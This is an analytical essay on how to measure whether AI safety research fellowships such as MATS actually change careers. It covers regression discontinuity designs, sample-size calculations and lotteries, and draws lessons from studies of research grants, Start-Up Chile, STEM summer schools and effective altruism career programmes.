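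The lines are necessary because applicants with higher scores would have done better even without the programme. Suppose that without the programme, an applicant at the cutoff score of 70 has a 40% chance of working in AI safety, that each extra point on the score adds one percentage point, and that the programme adds 15. Admitted applicants with scores between 70 and 80 then have an average chance of 40 + 5 + 15 = 60%, and rejected applicants with scores between 60 and 70 have an average chance of 35%. Comparing these averages would put the programme's effect at 25 points, but the lines meet the cutoff at 55% and 40%, which gives the correct answer of 15.

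For the study's main outcome, Thomas-Walters suggests full-time work in AI safety 18 months after the admission decision, with publications as a secondary measure. Eighteen months is about the minimum for MATS, because a fellow who takes the longest extension finishes about 15 months after starting and would have three months at most to find a job before their outcome was recorded.

The next step is to match the scores with careers. An analyst can look up jobs on LinkedIn and papers in conference proceedings, so nobody has to answer a survey. The main weakness of Clay's data is that it left out people who don't mention their fellowship. The analyst would avoid this by starting from a list of applicants' names. Someone who went back to software engineering would be as easy to find as someone at a safety organisation. But some people have no profile or an out-of-date one, and near misses who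 left the field might be more common among them.

Consent is the main legal obstacle. Applicants gave their details so that a programme could decide whether to admit them, not for a study of their careers. Thomas-Walters says that the programme would need either fresh consent or a documented legitimate-interests assessment, which weighs the organisation's need for the data against the interests of the people concerned. Names would be replaced with codes, and no results would identify anyone. Asking for fresh consent could bring back the problem of missing answers, because rejected applicants who have lost interest in AI safety are less likely to reply. For future rounds, she recommends a tick-box for consent on the application form. Kairos is building a database, Talent Commons, through which programmes could share information about applicants who agree to it.

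One critic, who drew on experience in global health, distrusted any study that looks back at existing data, because MATS could run the analysis privately and release it only if the results were flattering. Another commenter suggested that a programme should publish its definitions and planned analysis before anyone sees the data, and that the person who classifies the careers shouldn't know who got in. LinkedIn profiles often mention the fellowship, so someone else would have to remove that line first.

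### Programmes without a single cutoff

Thomas-Walters says that all 17 programmes score their applicants numerically, but a score is only useful for a near-miss study if it decides who gets in. At MATS, each stream ranks its own applicants. MATS places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in a round, so many mentors take only one or two people. A study would have to compare the last person who got an offer with the next person on the same mentor's list, and a mentor's first and second choices may differ a good deal.

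The summer 2026 round did have a numerical cutoff earlier on, when MATS used the composite score to decide who reached the last stage. But most people who reached that stage were not offered a place. Suppose 10% of applicants just above the cutoff became fellows and nobody just below it did. If the programme raised fellows' chances by 20 percentage points, the average for the group above the cutoff would rise by only two points. Detecting a gap that small would take nearly 10,000 applicants on each side, and MATS had about 2,200 in total.

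A commenter who had managed technical hiring described a round scored by a panel that failed because panellists used the same labels for different criteria. Where two people have scored the same application, a programme could check how far apart the scores are. Random disagreement near the cutoff helps the study because it makes admission closer to a coin toss. But a reviewer who raised a favourite's score to get them above the cutoff would spoil it.

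### How many people the study would need

A study can miss a real effect if it has too few people. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists, with a 5% chance of a false alarm if it doesn't. For two groups of equal size in which shares p₁ and p₂ work in AI safety, the number needed in each group is about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

Telling 80% from 60% takes about 80 people in each group (7.85 × 0.40 / 0.04). Telling 80% from 70% takes about 290 (7.85 × 0.37 / 0.01), more than three times as many.

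In the summer 2026 round, MATS made about 120 offers and put 63 people on the waiting list. With unequal groups, the smallest gap that a study could reliably detect is

2.8 × √(0.16/120 + 0.24/63) ≈ 0.20,

or 20 percentage points. The table gives the same calculation for other rounds, assuming that 80% of fellows work in AI safety. The number of near misses at LASR Labs and ARENA is an assumption, and the figures for such small groups are rough.

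| Round | Fellows | Near misses | Smallest gap detectable |
|---|---|---|---|
| LASR Labs, one round | 16 | 16 | 44 points |
| ARENA, one round | 30 | 30 | 33 points |
| MATS, summer 2026 | 120 | 63 | 20 points |
| Four MATS rounds of that size | 480 | 252 | 10 points |

The regression discontinuity needs even more people because it estimates a line on each side, and a line is least certain at its end, which is where the cutoff is. For a line fitted to n people whose scores vary around an average of s̄, the uncertainty (variance) of its value at the cutoff is

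(σ²/n) × [1 + (c − s̄)² / Var(s)],

where σ² is the variation in outcomes that the score doesn't explain. If scores are spread evenly over a window of width w on one side, the cutoff is w/2 from the average and Var(s) is w²/12. The fraction is then 3 and the bracket is 4, so the study needs four times as many people as a simple comparison of averages. It would take about 320 people a group to tell 80% from 60%, and the summer 2026 round at MATS could detect only a gap of about 40 points.

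Thomas-Walters recognises that most programmes are too small for this, and suggests pooling their data or comparing fellows with near misses without fitting any lines. The simple comparison is biased, but the bias may be small. In the earlier example of a programme that makes one overall judgement of each applicant, correlated at 0.3 with how strongly they were heading for the field, about 60% of the people with offers would have entered AI safety anyway, as would about 54% of the people on a waiting list like MATS's. The comparison would overstate the effect by roughly seven points, while a comparison with all rejected applicants would overstate it by about 25. The simple comparison needs only a quarter as many people as fitting lines does, so a seven-point bias is acceptable, provided that the analyst reports it.

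Pooling several programmes gives a larger sample, but the average could hide the difference between a programme that helps a lot and one that doesn't help at all. MATS could instead pool its own cohorts. Comparing its 250 to 348 alumni who graduated before 2025 with an equal number of near misses would be about enough to distinguish a rate of 80% from one of 70%. But for most of those years each stream reviewed its own applicants, so MATS might struggle to reconstruct which ones were near misses.

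Measuring how long people take to find their first AI safety job would suit Kidd's account of what MATS is for, and Thomas-Walters thinks it would make a study easier. If that time has a standard deviation of 12 months, a study of one MATS round could detect a difference of about five months. The analyst would also have to account for people who never find such a job.

A member of staff at the Centre for Effective Altruism worried that a small study would find no significant effect and readers would conclude that the programme doesn't work. If 75% of MATS fellows and 65% of waitlisted applicants worked in the field, the 95% confidence interval for the gap would run from about −4 to +24 points, which includes both no effect and a large one. That result would still rule out some claims, such as that nearly all fellows owe their careers to MATS.

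### People who get in from the waiting list

Some waitlisted applicants become fellows because others turn down their offers. Leaving these late admits out of the study would distort the comparison in a direction that is hard to predict. They may have been near the top of the list, which would leave a weaker comparison group, or they may have been the ones still free when a place came up, which would leave a group more likely to have found jobs. Moving them into the fellows' group has the same problem.

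The standard solution is to keep everyone in the group that the original decision put them in, and then correct for the people who switched:

effect on fellows = (gap in outcomes) / (gap in participation).

For example, if 95% of people with offers and 15% of people on the waiting list take part, the gap in participation is 80 points. A programme that raises its fellows' chances by 20 points would then produce a 16-point gap in outcomes, and dividing 16 by 0.8 recovers the 20-point effect. Because the smaller gap is harder to detect, the study needs about 1.6 times as many people as it would if the participation gap were 100 points.

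Reapplication causes the same problem more slowly. More than a quarter of the summer 2026 applicants to MATS had applied before, and MATS opened applications for an autumn round soon afterwards. A waitlisted applicant could get into a later MATS cohort, or into LASR Labs, before the 18-month follow-up. The study would then measure the benefit of getting into MATS at the first attempt instead of later or somewhere else. That estimate would help a funder decide whether MATS should have more places, but it would understate the benefit of fellowships as a whole.

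Rejection may also lead some near misses to give up on the field, which would make the gap between them and the fellows larger than the benefit of the training. This is probably less of a problem for applicants on a waiting list, who know they came close, than for people rejected outright.

### Choosing fellows by lottery

The critic who distrusted retrospective studies wanted MATS to go further and, for one round, choose fellows at random from its best applicants. Those chosen and those not chosen would then be equally promising on average, and the seven-point bias would disappear. The critic added that MATS might need to follow people for three to five years to measure whether the program speeds up careers.

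Kidd thought the downsides would be too great. He believes AI will be able to do most of what people can within only a few years, so every cohort matters, and slightly weaker fellows would waste the best mentors' time. MATS doesn't pay its mentors and regards them as its main clients. They choose the fellows, and MATS can't make them work with people they don't want. Kidd said that doing so would leave them dissatisfied even if it were possible. Good mentors are also much scarcer than good fellows. MATS's most important results, such as new organisations, usually take six to 18 months to appear, which he considers a long time to wait.

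Kidd also argued against his own position, saying that MATS might be choosing fellows badly and could perhaps improve quickly and cheaply. A panel of experts could assess fellows' research at the end of the programme, which would be faster than waiting to see how their careers develop. MATS's attempt at something similar isn't encouraging, since reviewers' scores for fellows' research plans hardly matched mentors' ratings. Kidd then asked how his critics would run a trial under these conditions.

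Thomas-Walters replied that the urgency is a reason to prefer her design, because it wouldn't change any cohort or assign mentors anyone they hadn't picked. The outcomes for people who applied before spring 2025 already exist. Kidd's objections are strong against a lottery, but only the one about staff time applies to a study of past applicants.

A lottery would also be less informative than its supporters suggest. Randomising removes bias but doesn't add people, so one MATS round of 120 fellows and 63 people left out could still detect only gaps of about 20 points or more. The critic conceded that a lottery wouldn't work at all if the cohorts were too small. But a lottery among applicants whom a mentor would be happy to supervise might lower quality only slightly, since MATS's data suggest that small differences between strong applicants predict performance poorly.

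The critic also admitted that a lottery would be a bit unfair, because the best applicant could miss out by chance. Another commenter replied that the order of the top applicants is mostly noise, so an openly announced lottery could be fairer than a ranking that looks more precise than it is. They suggested giving the losers a certificate showing that they had passed selection. This would ease their disappointment, but it would also change what the trial measures. If employers valued the certificate as much as a place on the programme, both groups would have an equivalent credential, so any remaining gap would have to come from skills, contacts and whatever else happens during the fellowship.

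### Fellows far above the cutoff

A comparison at the cutoff measures the programme's effect on the last people admitted, who may not be the people who matter most. The ML4Good commenter said the organisation runs its bootcamps mostly for the best three of about 15 participants, who often have more impact than the other 12 combined. ML4Good admits more because it can't be sure who the three will be, but it has never seen someone from the bottom tenth of its admissions ratings end up in the top tenth. A study of near misses would compare the 15th applicant with the 16th, so it would have no rejected applicants comparable to the top three.

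Thomas-Walters replied that the most impressive applicants are also the most likely to get into AI safety without help, so the programme may make the biggest difference near the cutoff. She accepts that her design would show whether to admit 70 people instead of 60, but not whether the programme should exist.

Her reply is persuasive about a fellowship's effect on whether someone enters the field, but less so about its effect on what they do there. If one person in a cohort of 60 will contribute as much as the other 59 combined, making that person 10% more effective is worth as much as making all the others 10% more effective, even if that person was certain to have a career in AI safety anyway. Hobbhahn's claim about Apollo Research is of this kind.

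Application scores might underrate some outstanding people, in which case a few would be near the cutoff. The senior researcher in Chan's article, for example, had initially rated one of the two strongest people below average. But outstanding people are so rare that a study of one round would have perhaps two among the fellows and one among the near misses. Counting founders would be a little easier. MATS says that about 10% of its alumni have started something, and if the rate for near misses were 5%, a study would need about 430 people in each group to detect the difference. Case histories may be the only evidence available about effects on the very best fellows.

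### Asking employers about displacement

Thomas-Walters points out that even a perfect study of applicants would not show whether the employer could have hired someone equally good. None of the 17 programmes has published anything on this. The nearest example she found is from 80,000 Hours, which reported 15 cases where its headhunting led an organisation to hire a candidate it wasn't otherwise considering.

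Displacement could also distort the study of near misses, because fellows and near misses apply for the same jobs. Suppose 60 of every 100 people in each group would have found work in AI safety without the programme, and its only effect is that fellows win five jobs that would have gone to near misses. Then 65 fellows and 55 near misses have jobs, and the study finds an effect of 10 percentage points although the field hasn't gained anyone.

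Thomas-Walters, discussing how scarce good candidates are, cites a review by Weronika Żurek. Żurek estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will finish research programmes in 2026, and that the field is mainly short of senior mentors, grantmakers and experienced people to run organisations. If Żurek is right, many new researchers will compete for the same junior posts.

Employers could help to settle this. Thomas-Walters suggests asking hiring managers, when they hire a fellow, who else was on the final shortlist and what they would have done if the fellow hadn't applied. She would also look at how long vacancies stay open and how often employers readvertise them. The same managers could say what it would have cost them to find the person without the fellowship.

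## Grants, accelerators and summer schools tested with a comparison group

Economists and sociologists have used comparison groups to study research grants, a start-up accelerator and summer schools for teenagers, all of which turn away most of their applicants. No alignment fellowship has published a study of this kind. None of the programmes studied closely resembles MATS or ARENA, but they all pick promising people and try to improve their careers. Their results give some idea of how large a fellowship's training effect could be and where to look for it.

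### Dutch grants for new researchers

The main Dutch science funder gives early-career grants of €250,000 to people who have recently finished a doctorate. It scores the proposals and funds only those above a threshold. In *The Matthew effect in science funding*, Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018) compared applicants one or two ranks above the threshold with those one or two ranks below it, a method called regression discontinuity. The Matthew effect is the tendency of early success to bring later success, even between people of equal talent.

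| Outcome | Narrow losers | Narrow winners |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 10% | 26% |
| Full professor 10 to 16 years later | 19% | 28% |

The first two differences are very unlikely to be due to chance (P < 0.001), and the evidence for the third is weaker (P < 0.05). After eight years, the narrow winners had also received about €180,000 more from later competitions than the narrow losers. Applicants at neighbouring ranks elsewhere in the list didn't differ significantly, which suggests that the grant caused the gap.

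Publications, citations and the h-index (a researcher with an h-index of 10 has ten papers with at least ten citations each) showed no jump at the threshold, which suggests that the money didn't make winners better researchers. Higher-ranked applicants had better records, but this was equally true before the competition. Bol and colleagues suggest that later reviewers took the first grant as a sign of quality, which would be a credential effect. They accept that winners may also have had more time to write a good second proposal.

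The narrow losers' own decisions explain part of the gap. They were no more likely than the winners to have left academia or moved abroad, but fewer of them entered the next competition. In the table, 25% of narrow losers who applied for a mid-career grant won one (10/40), compared with 44% of narrow winners (26/59). If the losers had applied as often as the winners but kept their own success rate, about 15% of them would have won (0.59 × 0.25), which closes five of the 16 points. If they had kept their own application rate but had the winners' success rate, about 18% would have won (0.40 × 0.44), and the remaining eight points would be due to the difference in applications. By this rough estimate, that difference accounts for between a third and a half of the effect, assuming that the losers who didn't apply were as good as those who did.

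Bol and colleagues also found that the best-ranked applicants went on to collect about €450,000 more than the worst-ranked ones. The €180,000 effect of narrowly winning is 40% of that gap. The other 60% reflects differences between the applicants, including whatever made the committee rank them as it did. An average winner and an average loser are closer together than the two ends of the list, so the grant probably accounts for more than 40% of the gap between them.

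A study of near misses at an alignment fellowship could produce the same pattern as the Dutch results. A gap in jobs but not in publications would point to the credential or to discouragement among the near misses. The Dutch results are therefore a good argument for keeping publications as a secondary outcome, as Thomas-Walters suggested in her proposed study. Much of the Dutch gain was probably also displacement, since a mid-career grant that goes to a narrow winner can't go to somebody else.

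### Fellowships for American postdocs

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds biomedical research, including fellowships for postdocs (researchers between a doctorate and a permanent post). Jacob and Lefgren, in *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, studied everyone who applied for these fellowships or for the NIH's standard research grants from 1980 to 2000. Both kinds of award led to about one additional publication over the next five years, an increase of 20% for postdocs and 7% for holders of the standard grant. This implies that they would otherwise have published about five and 14 papers respectively.

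An ordinary regression and a regression discontinuity both gave an effect of about one publication, so selection doesn't seem to have distorted the simpler estimate much in this case.

Jacob and Lefgren think the effect may be small partly because applicants who are turned down for an NIH grant find funding elsewhere. This is the problem of substitutes again, as when someone who narrowly misses a place in MATS gets into LASR Labs.

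Substitutes for a fellowship are also easier to find when a field has more money. According to *Advancing biomedical science through investments in elite training*, fewer people applied for NIH postdoctoral fellowships in the years when federal funding for biomedical research doubled. The likely reason is that more postdocs could draw a salary from their supervisor's grant. If funding for AI safety keeps growing, the training effect of any one alignment fellowship may shrink for the same reason, even if the fellowship's quality doesn't change.

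*The Impact of Postdoctoral Fellowships on a Future Independent Career* found that winning a fellowship had a positive but modest effect on careers among people who applied between 1996 and 2008. It raised the probability of a later NIH research award by 6.3 to 8.2 percentage points. The increase was 4.6 to 6.1 points for the standard research grant, which is a sign that someone runs their own research.

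An effect of this size would be hard to detect at an alignment fellowship. Distinguishing a placement rate of 80% from one of 72% would take about 440 fellows and 440 near misses, by the formula for two equal groups (7.85 × 0.36 / 0.0064). That is nearly four MATS rounds of 120 fellows, each with as many near misses as fellows.

*Advancing biomedical science* reports "significant limitations" in using a regression discontinuity on NIH review scores and recommends testing whether the method is valid before applying it, a caution that also applies to Thomas-Walters's design. NIH staff put a lot of effort into choosing candidates, and scores are a poor guide to who was funded if staff also use their own judgement. If they fund someone below the cutoff because that person looks especially promising, comparing funded and unfunded applicants reintroduces the selection effect. MATS mentors have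 even more freedom to choose than NIH staff.

### Start-Up Chile

An accelerator is a short programme that helps new companies grow. The Chilean government funds Start-Up Chile, which gives founders about $40,000 without taking a share of the company, and six months of office space in Santiago. After two months, participants can compete for a place in its entrepreneurship school. In *The Effects of Business Accelerators on Venture Performance*, Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee (2017) estimated the effect of the money and office space separately from the effect of adding the school. Leatherbee sat on the programme's advisory board at the time.

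The analysis of the money and office space covered seven cohorts with 3,258 applicants, of whom 616 took part. Outside judges scored the applications, and the programme normally took the top 100 in each round. Participants were 5.6 percentage points more likely than rejected applicants to raise capital afterwards, after adjusting for differences such as the founder's age and whether the company had already raised money. Among applicants near the cutoff, the estimated effects on fundraising, staff numbers and survival were all statistically insignificant, and some were positive and others negative depending on the method.

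One explanation is that the judges were good at spotting companies that would have raised money anyway. However, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit from the money. Some high-ranked companies turned down their places, and the programme sometimes chose lower-ranked ones, so ranking above the cutoff raised the probability of taking part by only about 17 percentage points. The usual correction for incomplete participation divides the estimated effect of ranking above the cutoff by 0.17, which also multiplies any random error by about six.

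The school had a clearer cutoff. In four cohorts, 276 companies pitched to judges and 59 got in. Companies that scored 3.6 or more were about 52 percentage points more likely to get a place. The table shows the results for the school, measured within five years of a company entering the accelerator.

| Outcome | Estimate at the cutoff |
|---|---|
| Probability of raising capital | +21 percentage points (P = 0.074) |
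| Average capital raised | $37,000 without the school, $112,000 with it |
| Average number of employees | 0.9 without the school, 1.8 with it (P = 0.095) |
| Survival | No detectable effect |

The P-value for raising capital implies a 95% interval of about −2 to +44 points. Removing one influential company raises the P-value to 0.115. Companies just above the cutoff were also more likely to have raised money before joining, mostly from family and friends, though adjusting for this hardly changed the results.

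The estimate at the cutoff is more than twice the raw gap of 9.1 points between companies that attended the school and those that didn't. If judges pick the best companies, the raw gap should be larger than the estimate at the cutoff. Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee argue that companies near the cutoff had more to gain, because the top scorers already had the skills and contacts the school offered. Thomas-Walters made the same argument about fellows who would get into AI safety without help. But 9.1 is well inside the cutoff estimate's interval of −2 to +44, so the difference could also be noise.

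The school involved little teaching. Companies had half-hour monthly meetings with staff, other founders and industry experts, where they set goals and reported on their progress. With four months of the programme left, these meetings can't have taken more than a few hours in total. The companies also represented the programme at public events, met its prominent guests, and were advertised on its website and in news releases. Founders may work harder when someone checks on them every month, but publicity and introductions probably explain much of the tripling of investment. Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee say they can't tell which part of the school mattered.

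Like the school, the MATS extension goes to people selected partway through a programme. A study comparing fellows who narrowly got the extension with those who narrowly missed it would estimate what the extra months add to the career of someone who has already done MATS. It couldn't estimate the value of the first 12 weeks.

### A lottery for summer schools

The best evidence comes from a randomised trial. An unnamed elite technical university in the northeastern United States runs free summer programmes in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) for high-school students, mostly from groups under-represented in those fields. Cohodes, Ho and Robles (2022), in *STEM Summer Programs for Underrepresented Youth Increase STEM Degrees*, followed 2,084 applicants from 2014 to 2016 until six years after high school. The university offered 231 of them places on a six-week residential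 programme, 308 on a one-week version and 472 on a six-month online version. The other 1,073 were the control group.

The university, like Kidd, had reservations about leaving the best applicants' places to chance, so it split the shortlist by rating. Everyone in the top group got a place, and the lottery decided which of the three programmes each student attended. In the lower group, the lottery decided who got a place on the online programme and who got none. (The 2014 round was slightly more complicated.) MATS could do something similar by letting mentors take their first choices and holding a lottery for the last few places.

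This arrangement has a cost. No student had a chance of both the six-week programme and no programme at all, so the researchers had to link the two groups through the online programme:

effect of six weeks = (six weeks − online, in the top group) + (online − nothing, in the lower group).

For STEM degrees this gives 8.8 + 3.0 = 11.8 percentage points, which is correct only if the online programme would have helped the top group as much as it helped the lower one. The table shows the researchers' main estimates, which pool all the students and rely on a similar assumption. Effects are in percentage points, each followed by its 95% margin of error, calculated here from the published standard errors.

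| Outcome | Control group | Six weeks | One week | Online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Went straight to a four-year college | 88% | +2.9 (±4.9) | +3.6 (±5.9) | +1.3 (±3.1) |
| Graduated within six years | 77% | +2.5 (±7.1) | +8.8 (±7.4) | +4.0 (±3.7) |
| Graduated from an elite college | 43% | +11.5 (±12.0) | +14.8 (±10.6) | +9.4 (±7.3) |
| Graduated from the host university | 4% | +15.9 (±7.1) | +4.5 (±7.3) | +3.6 (±3.7) |
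| Earned a STEM degree | 52% | +11.5 (±12.3) | +11.5 (±10.8) | +2.8 (±4.3) |

In the first row, about 91% of students in the six-week programme went straight to a four-year college, but so did 88% of the students who applied but received no programme. The difference is well within the margin of error, so the 91% placement rate alone does not show that the programme sent more students to college. The programmes changed which colleges students attended far more than whether they went. If alignment fellowships work the same way, a study that recorded only whether fellows worked in AI safety would miss any gains for those who would have entered the field anyway but ended up in better jobs or on stronger teams.

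The control group also shows the strength of selection, since 67% of its graduates took STEM degrees, compared with 36% of all US graduates in 2019. This gap of 31 percentage points existed without any summer programme and is much larger than the effect of any of the three programmes.

Cohodes and colleagues studied how summer programmes lasting a few weeks could affect students' degrees six years later. The programmes didn't make students more interested in STEM, since 93% of both groups planned to major in it when the summer ended. Students with offers reported better study skills and did slightly better on a calculus question, though the calculus difference could easily be chance. The largest change was in where they applied. About 32% of the control group applied to the host university, compared with 78% of students with six-week offers. The programmes also raised applications to other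 elite colleges. Graduation rates rose by roughly as much as one would expect from more students attending colleges with higher graduation rates.

The credential probably mattered too, but mostly at the host university. The host was about 14 percentage points more likely to admit applicants who had been offered a place in the six-week programme than applicants in the control group. The gap was about ten points when the control group included only students who had done another STEM activity that summer, though with so few students it could be due to chance. At other elite colleges, the programmes had little or no advantage over other summer activities.

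College enrolment records gave the researchers much more reliable main results than survey data would have. In the first follow-up survey, 85 to 90% of students with offers replied, but only 65% of the control group did, even though everyone who replied got a $25 gift card. A survey of rejected MATS applicants would probably have a similar gap in replies.

The trial also offers some evidence on whether strong or marginal applicants benefit more. The six-week programme helped higher- and lower-rated students about equally. The online programme raised graduation from an elite college more for higher-rated students than for lower-rated ones, and the one-week programme did the same for graduation from the host university. These two results are the opposite of what Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee inferred in Chile, and they support the view that a study of near misses could understate a fellowship's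 effect on its best fellows. But even the lower-rated students were strong, since all of them were among the 600 to 750 selected from a pool of over 2,000.

### Colleges and the applications people make

Graduates of selective colleges earn more, but they were also more promising to begin with, so the effects of selection and training are hard to separate, as they are for fellowships. The economists Stacy Dale and Alan Krueger compared students who had applied to and been accepted by similar sets of colleges but attended different ones. They used applications because where someone applies reflects ambition and self-confidence that grades miss. After this adjustment, much of the apparent benefit of attending a more selective college disappeared.

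Cohodes and colleagues cite Dale and Krueger's 2014 paper and several later studies as evidence that better colleges raise earnings, especially for students from under-represented groups. They also cite Zachary Bleemer's finding that such students gained in education and earnings when affirmative action got them into more selective University of California campuses. Other economists have found some evidence that students can do worse at colleges they are underprepared for.

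Alignment fellowships could use Dale and Krueger's method, which doesn't require a score or a cutoff. If application forms asked which other programmes people had applied to, an analyst could compare fellows with people who made the same applications and had the same offers. Some people presumably get offers from both MATS and LASR Labs. Comparing the later careers of those who chose each programme would remove much of the self-selection, but it would show only whether one fellowship is better than the other. To learn whether a fellowship is better than none, the analyst would need people who turned down an offer for an ordinary job, and there may be few of them.

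### How far the results apply to a three-month fellowship

Three of these evaluations report both a simpler comparison and an estimate at the cutoff, but their results differ too much to suggest a general rule.

| Programme and outcome | Simpler comparison | Estimate at the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch early-career grant, later funding | €450,000 (best against worst applicants) | €180,000 |
| NIH postdoctoral fellowship, publications | About 1 | About 1 |
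| Start-Up Chile, money and office, raising capital | +5.6 points | Not distinguishable from zero |
| Start-Up Chile, school added, raising capital | +9.1 points | +21 points (about −2 to +44) |

In Chile, selection inflated the simpler comparison's estimate of the effect of the money and office space. It seems to have made no difference to the estimated effect of NIH grants on publications. Readers therefore can't subtract a standard amount for selection from MATS's 75%. The right amount depends on how well the programme picks people and on what the people it rejects do next.

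A programme's length seems to matter less than one might expect. The one-week summer programme had about the same estimated effect on STEM degrees as the six-week one, although the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a real difference. *Residential versus Online?* (Cohodes, Ho and colleagues, 2024) reports that all three versions raised graduation within six years, although the estimate for the six-week programme is too imprecise to confirm this by itself. Students attended these programmes just before choosing where to apply. Many ARENA and MATS participants are likewise about to look for a first job in the field. Five weeks could matter a great deal if they lead someone to apply for jobs that they would otherwise have thought out of reach.

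MATS fellows get much more supervision than the companies in Chile did, and probably learn more from it, though none of these studies tests that directly. The NIH fellowships led to one extra paper in five years, but the other programmes had their effects mostly through applications, recognition and contacts. Skill could still be a larger part of what alignment fellowships add, since hardly any university teaches alignment research, but evidence for that has to come from the fellowships themselves.

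The credential's value depends on who is judging the applicant. Reviewers of Dutch grants must judge applicants' promise by their past achievements, so an earlier grant is bound to count. An employer in AI safety can set a work test, as Anthropic and OpenAI do for their joint MATS stream, or phone the applicant's mentor. The fellowship's name should therefore matter less, though employers may still use it to choose whom to test. The summer school results suggest that the credential helps most inside the organisation that gave it. Anthropic's fellowship is the closest parallel, because the company hires many of its own fellows.

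None of the studies counts the people whom the winners displaced, and displacement is the effect for which the size of the field matters most. The six-week summer programme made offers to about 80 students a year and raised their enrolment at the host university by 17 percentage points, or about 13 extra students a year. If these students displaced 13 others, most of the 13 presumably went to another good university. A rejected candidate in AI safety has far fewer alternatives. If junior posts are as scarce as Żurek's review suggests, a fellowship could help its fellows as much as the summer school helped its students and still add few researchers to the field.

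## Controlled tests of career programmes in the effective altruism movement

Academic researchers evaluated the Dutch grants, Start-Up Chile and the summer schools. Most alignment fellowships have a few staff and no evaluator, so smaller programmes are a better guide to the kind of evaluation they could run. The effective altruism movement, which includes the Yale and London School of Economics groups, supplies some of the applicants and money for alignment fellowships. Three groups in or close to the movement have tested a conference, careers advice and a workshop against a comparison group. These programmes take far less time than MATS or ARENA, so the tests are more useful as trial runs of the method than as estimates of a fellowship's effects.

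### Conference attendees and non-attendees

The Centre for Effective Altruism supports EAGx conferences, which independent organisers run around the world, and judges them mainly by asking attendees what they gained. James Fodor and Miles Tidmarsh, from the committee of the 2023 conference in Australia, thought that people who had enjoyed a conference would overstate its value, so they wrote a survey with no questions about the conference. The questions covered how many of the movement's events people had attended in the past six months, how much they had donated, how they ranked different causes, and when they had last volunteered or applied for a job at an effective altruism organisation.

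Attendees answered surveys just before the conference and about six months later, as did a comparison group of people who didn't attend, many of them from the conference's mailing list. In the first survey, 65 attendees and 69 non-attendees responded, and 38 and 40 of them answered the second. Each group lost about 42% of its respondents, even though everyone who finished got a sticker and A$50 to give to a charity.

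The groups differed from the start. Attendees had been to 5.7 events in the previous six months and non-attendees to 3.1. Attendees could also ask a favour of 12.9 people in the movement, against 4.9. Fodor and Tidmarsh therefore compared how much each group changed, a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = (attendees after − attendees before) − (non-attendees after − non-attendees before).

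The groups can start at different levels, but the method assumes they would have changed by the same amount without the conference.

The donation results are an example of how this assumption can fail. Attendees gave A$43 more in the six months before the second survey than in the six months before the first, and non-attendees gave A$1,263 less, so the estimated effect of the conference is A$1,306 per person (p = 0.004). But only the first period included June, when the Australian tax year ends and many people make their annual donation. The non-attendees seem to have included more professionals who give once a year, so their donations appeared to fall sharply. Without three large donors of this kind, the estimate fell to A$341 (p = 0.09).

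None of the other 19 numerical measures showed a significant effect, and for most of them Fodor and Tidmarsh could rule out effects larger than about 20%. The study could easily have missed a smaller effect. One reader calculated that a study of this size would have only a 23% chance of detecting a 0.2-point effect of the conference on the survey's scales, and that raising the chance to 80% would take about 200 people in each group. A 0.2-point shift could mean that one person in five had moved up a level, for example from having last volunteered a few months ago to a few weeks ago.

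Several readers objected that the study would have missed the conference's main benefits. Someone who goes every year, and stays involved because of it, would give much the same answers in both surveys, because last year's conference would still be affecting them during the period the first survey covers. Fodor and Tidmarsh's side replied that an effect that fades within months should still be stronger just after a conference than just before the next one. The objection matters less for fellowships, because most people do a given fellowship once.

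Another objection is that a few attendees may get nearly all the benefit. If one in ten changes career because of someone they met, the study had about four such people. A member of the Centre's events team welcomed the result as evidence against some of the Centre's claims about conferences, but didn't expect it to change the Centre's reasons for running them, which are mostly about those few people. That may be right, but the case for the conferences then depends on a benefit that no study of this size could confirm or refute. Organisers who specified the expected benefit before a study started would at least know whether the study could detect it.

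### Turning applicants away at random

Animal Advocacy Careers (AAC), a charity that helps people find work improving animals' lives, ran two randomised trials, one of an advice call lasting about an hour and one of a nine-week online course on animal advocacy and career planning. AAC publicly registered its plans beforehand. In both trials, it invited half of the applicants to take part and emailed the other half to apologise that it couldn't offer them the service.

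AAC received 134 applications for the calls and invited 68 people, of whom 62 had a call. It received 321 applications for the course and invited 161 people, of whom 120 completed at least a tenth of the material and 42 finished it. AAC surveyed all applicants six months after they applied, asking about their attitudes, their career plans, what they had done about their careers, and how much good they expected to do as a result of recent changes in their plans.

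People invited to a call reported doing more about their careers than those Animal Advocacy Careers (AAC) had turned away. The share who had found a new role in which they thought they could do more for animals was about 10 percentage points higher, and the share who had changed which charities they supported was about 20 points higher. The course seemed to affect plans more than actions, with the share of people reporting small changes to their long-term career plans about 20 points higher. Neither service changed attitudes.

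The comparison included everyone AAC had invited, but only 44% of those invited to the course completed at least 70% of it. If the others gained nothing, the usual correction for incomplete participation puts the effect on those who completed that much at about 2.3 times the published figure (1/0.44).

Randomisation made the groups similar when people applied, but they differed by the time of the survey. Animal Advocacy Careers considers the study's most serious flaw to be that one group lost more people than the other (differential attrition). A researcher who had advised on the study pointed out that more people had dropped out of the control group, and that the remaining groups differed in characteristics the services couldn't have changed. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, reanalysed the data using other methods and found effects of similar size, none of them statistically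 significant.

The adviser suggested Lee bounds, which estimate how far unequal dropout could have skewed the result. Suppose, for example, that 80% of the invited group and 60% of the control group reply, and that 50% of the invited respondents and 40% of the control respondents have a new role. The apparent effect is 10 percentage points. The method assumes that an invitation never makes anyone less likely to reply, so 20 of every 80 invited respondents are people who wouldn't have replied if AAC had turned them away. If all 20 have new roles, the share among the other 60 is 20/60, or 33%. If none of them do, it is 40/60, or 67%. Subtracting the control group's 40% puts the effect on people who would have replied either way between −7 and +27 points.

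The answers themselves may also be biased. People AAC helped had more reason to report progress than people it turned away. The course taught participants how to think about doing good through their careers, so it could have changed which jobs they counted as helping animals. To avoid both problems, AAC compared applicants' LinkedIn profiles from when they applied with their profiles 7.5 to 13 months later. It found the results promising but acknowledged that its judgements were subjective and that most people would have needed longer to act on their plans.

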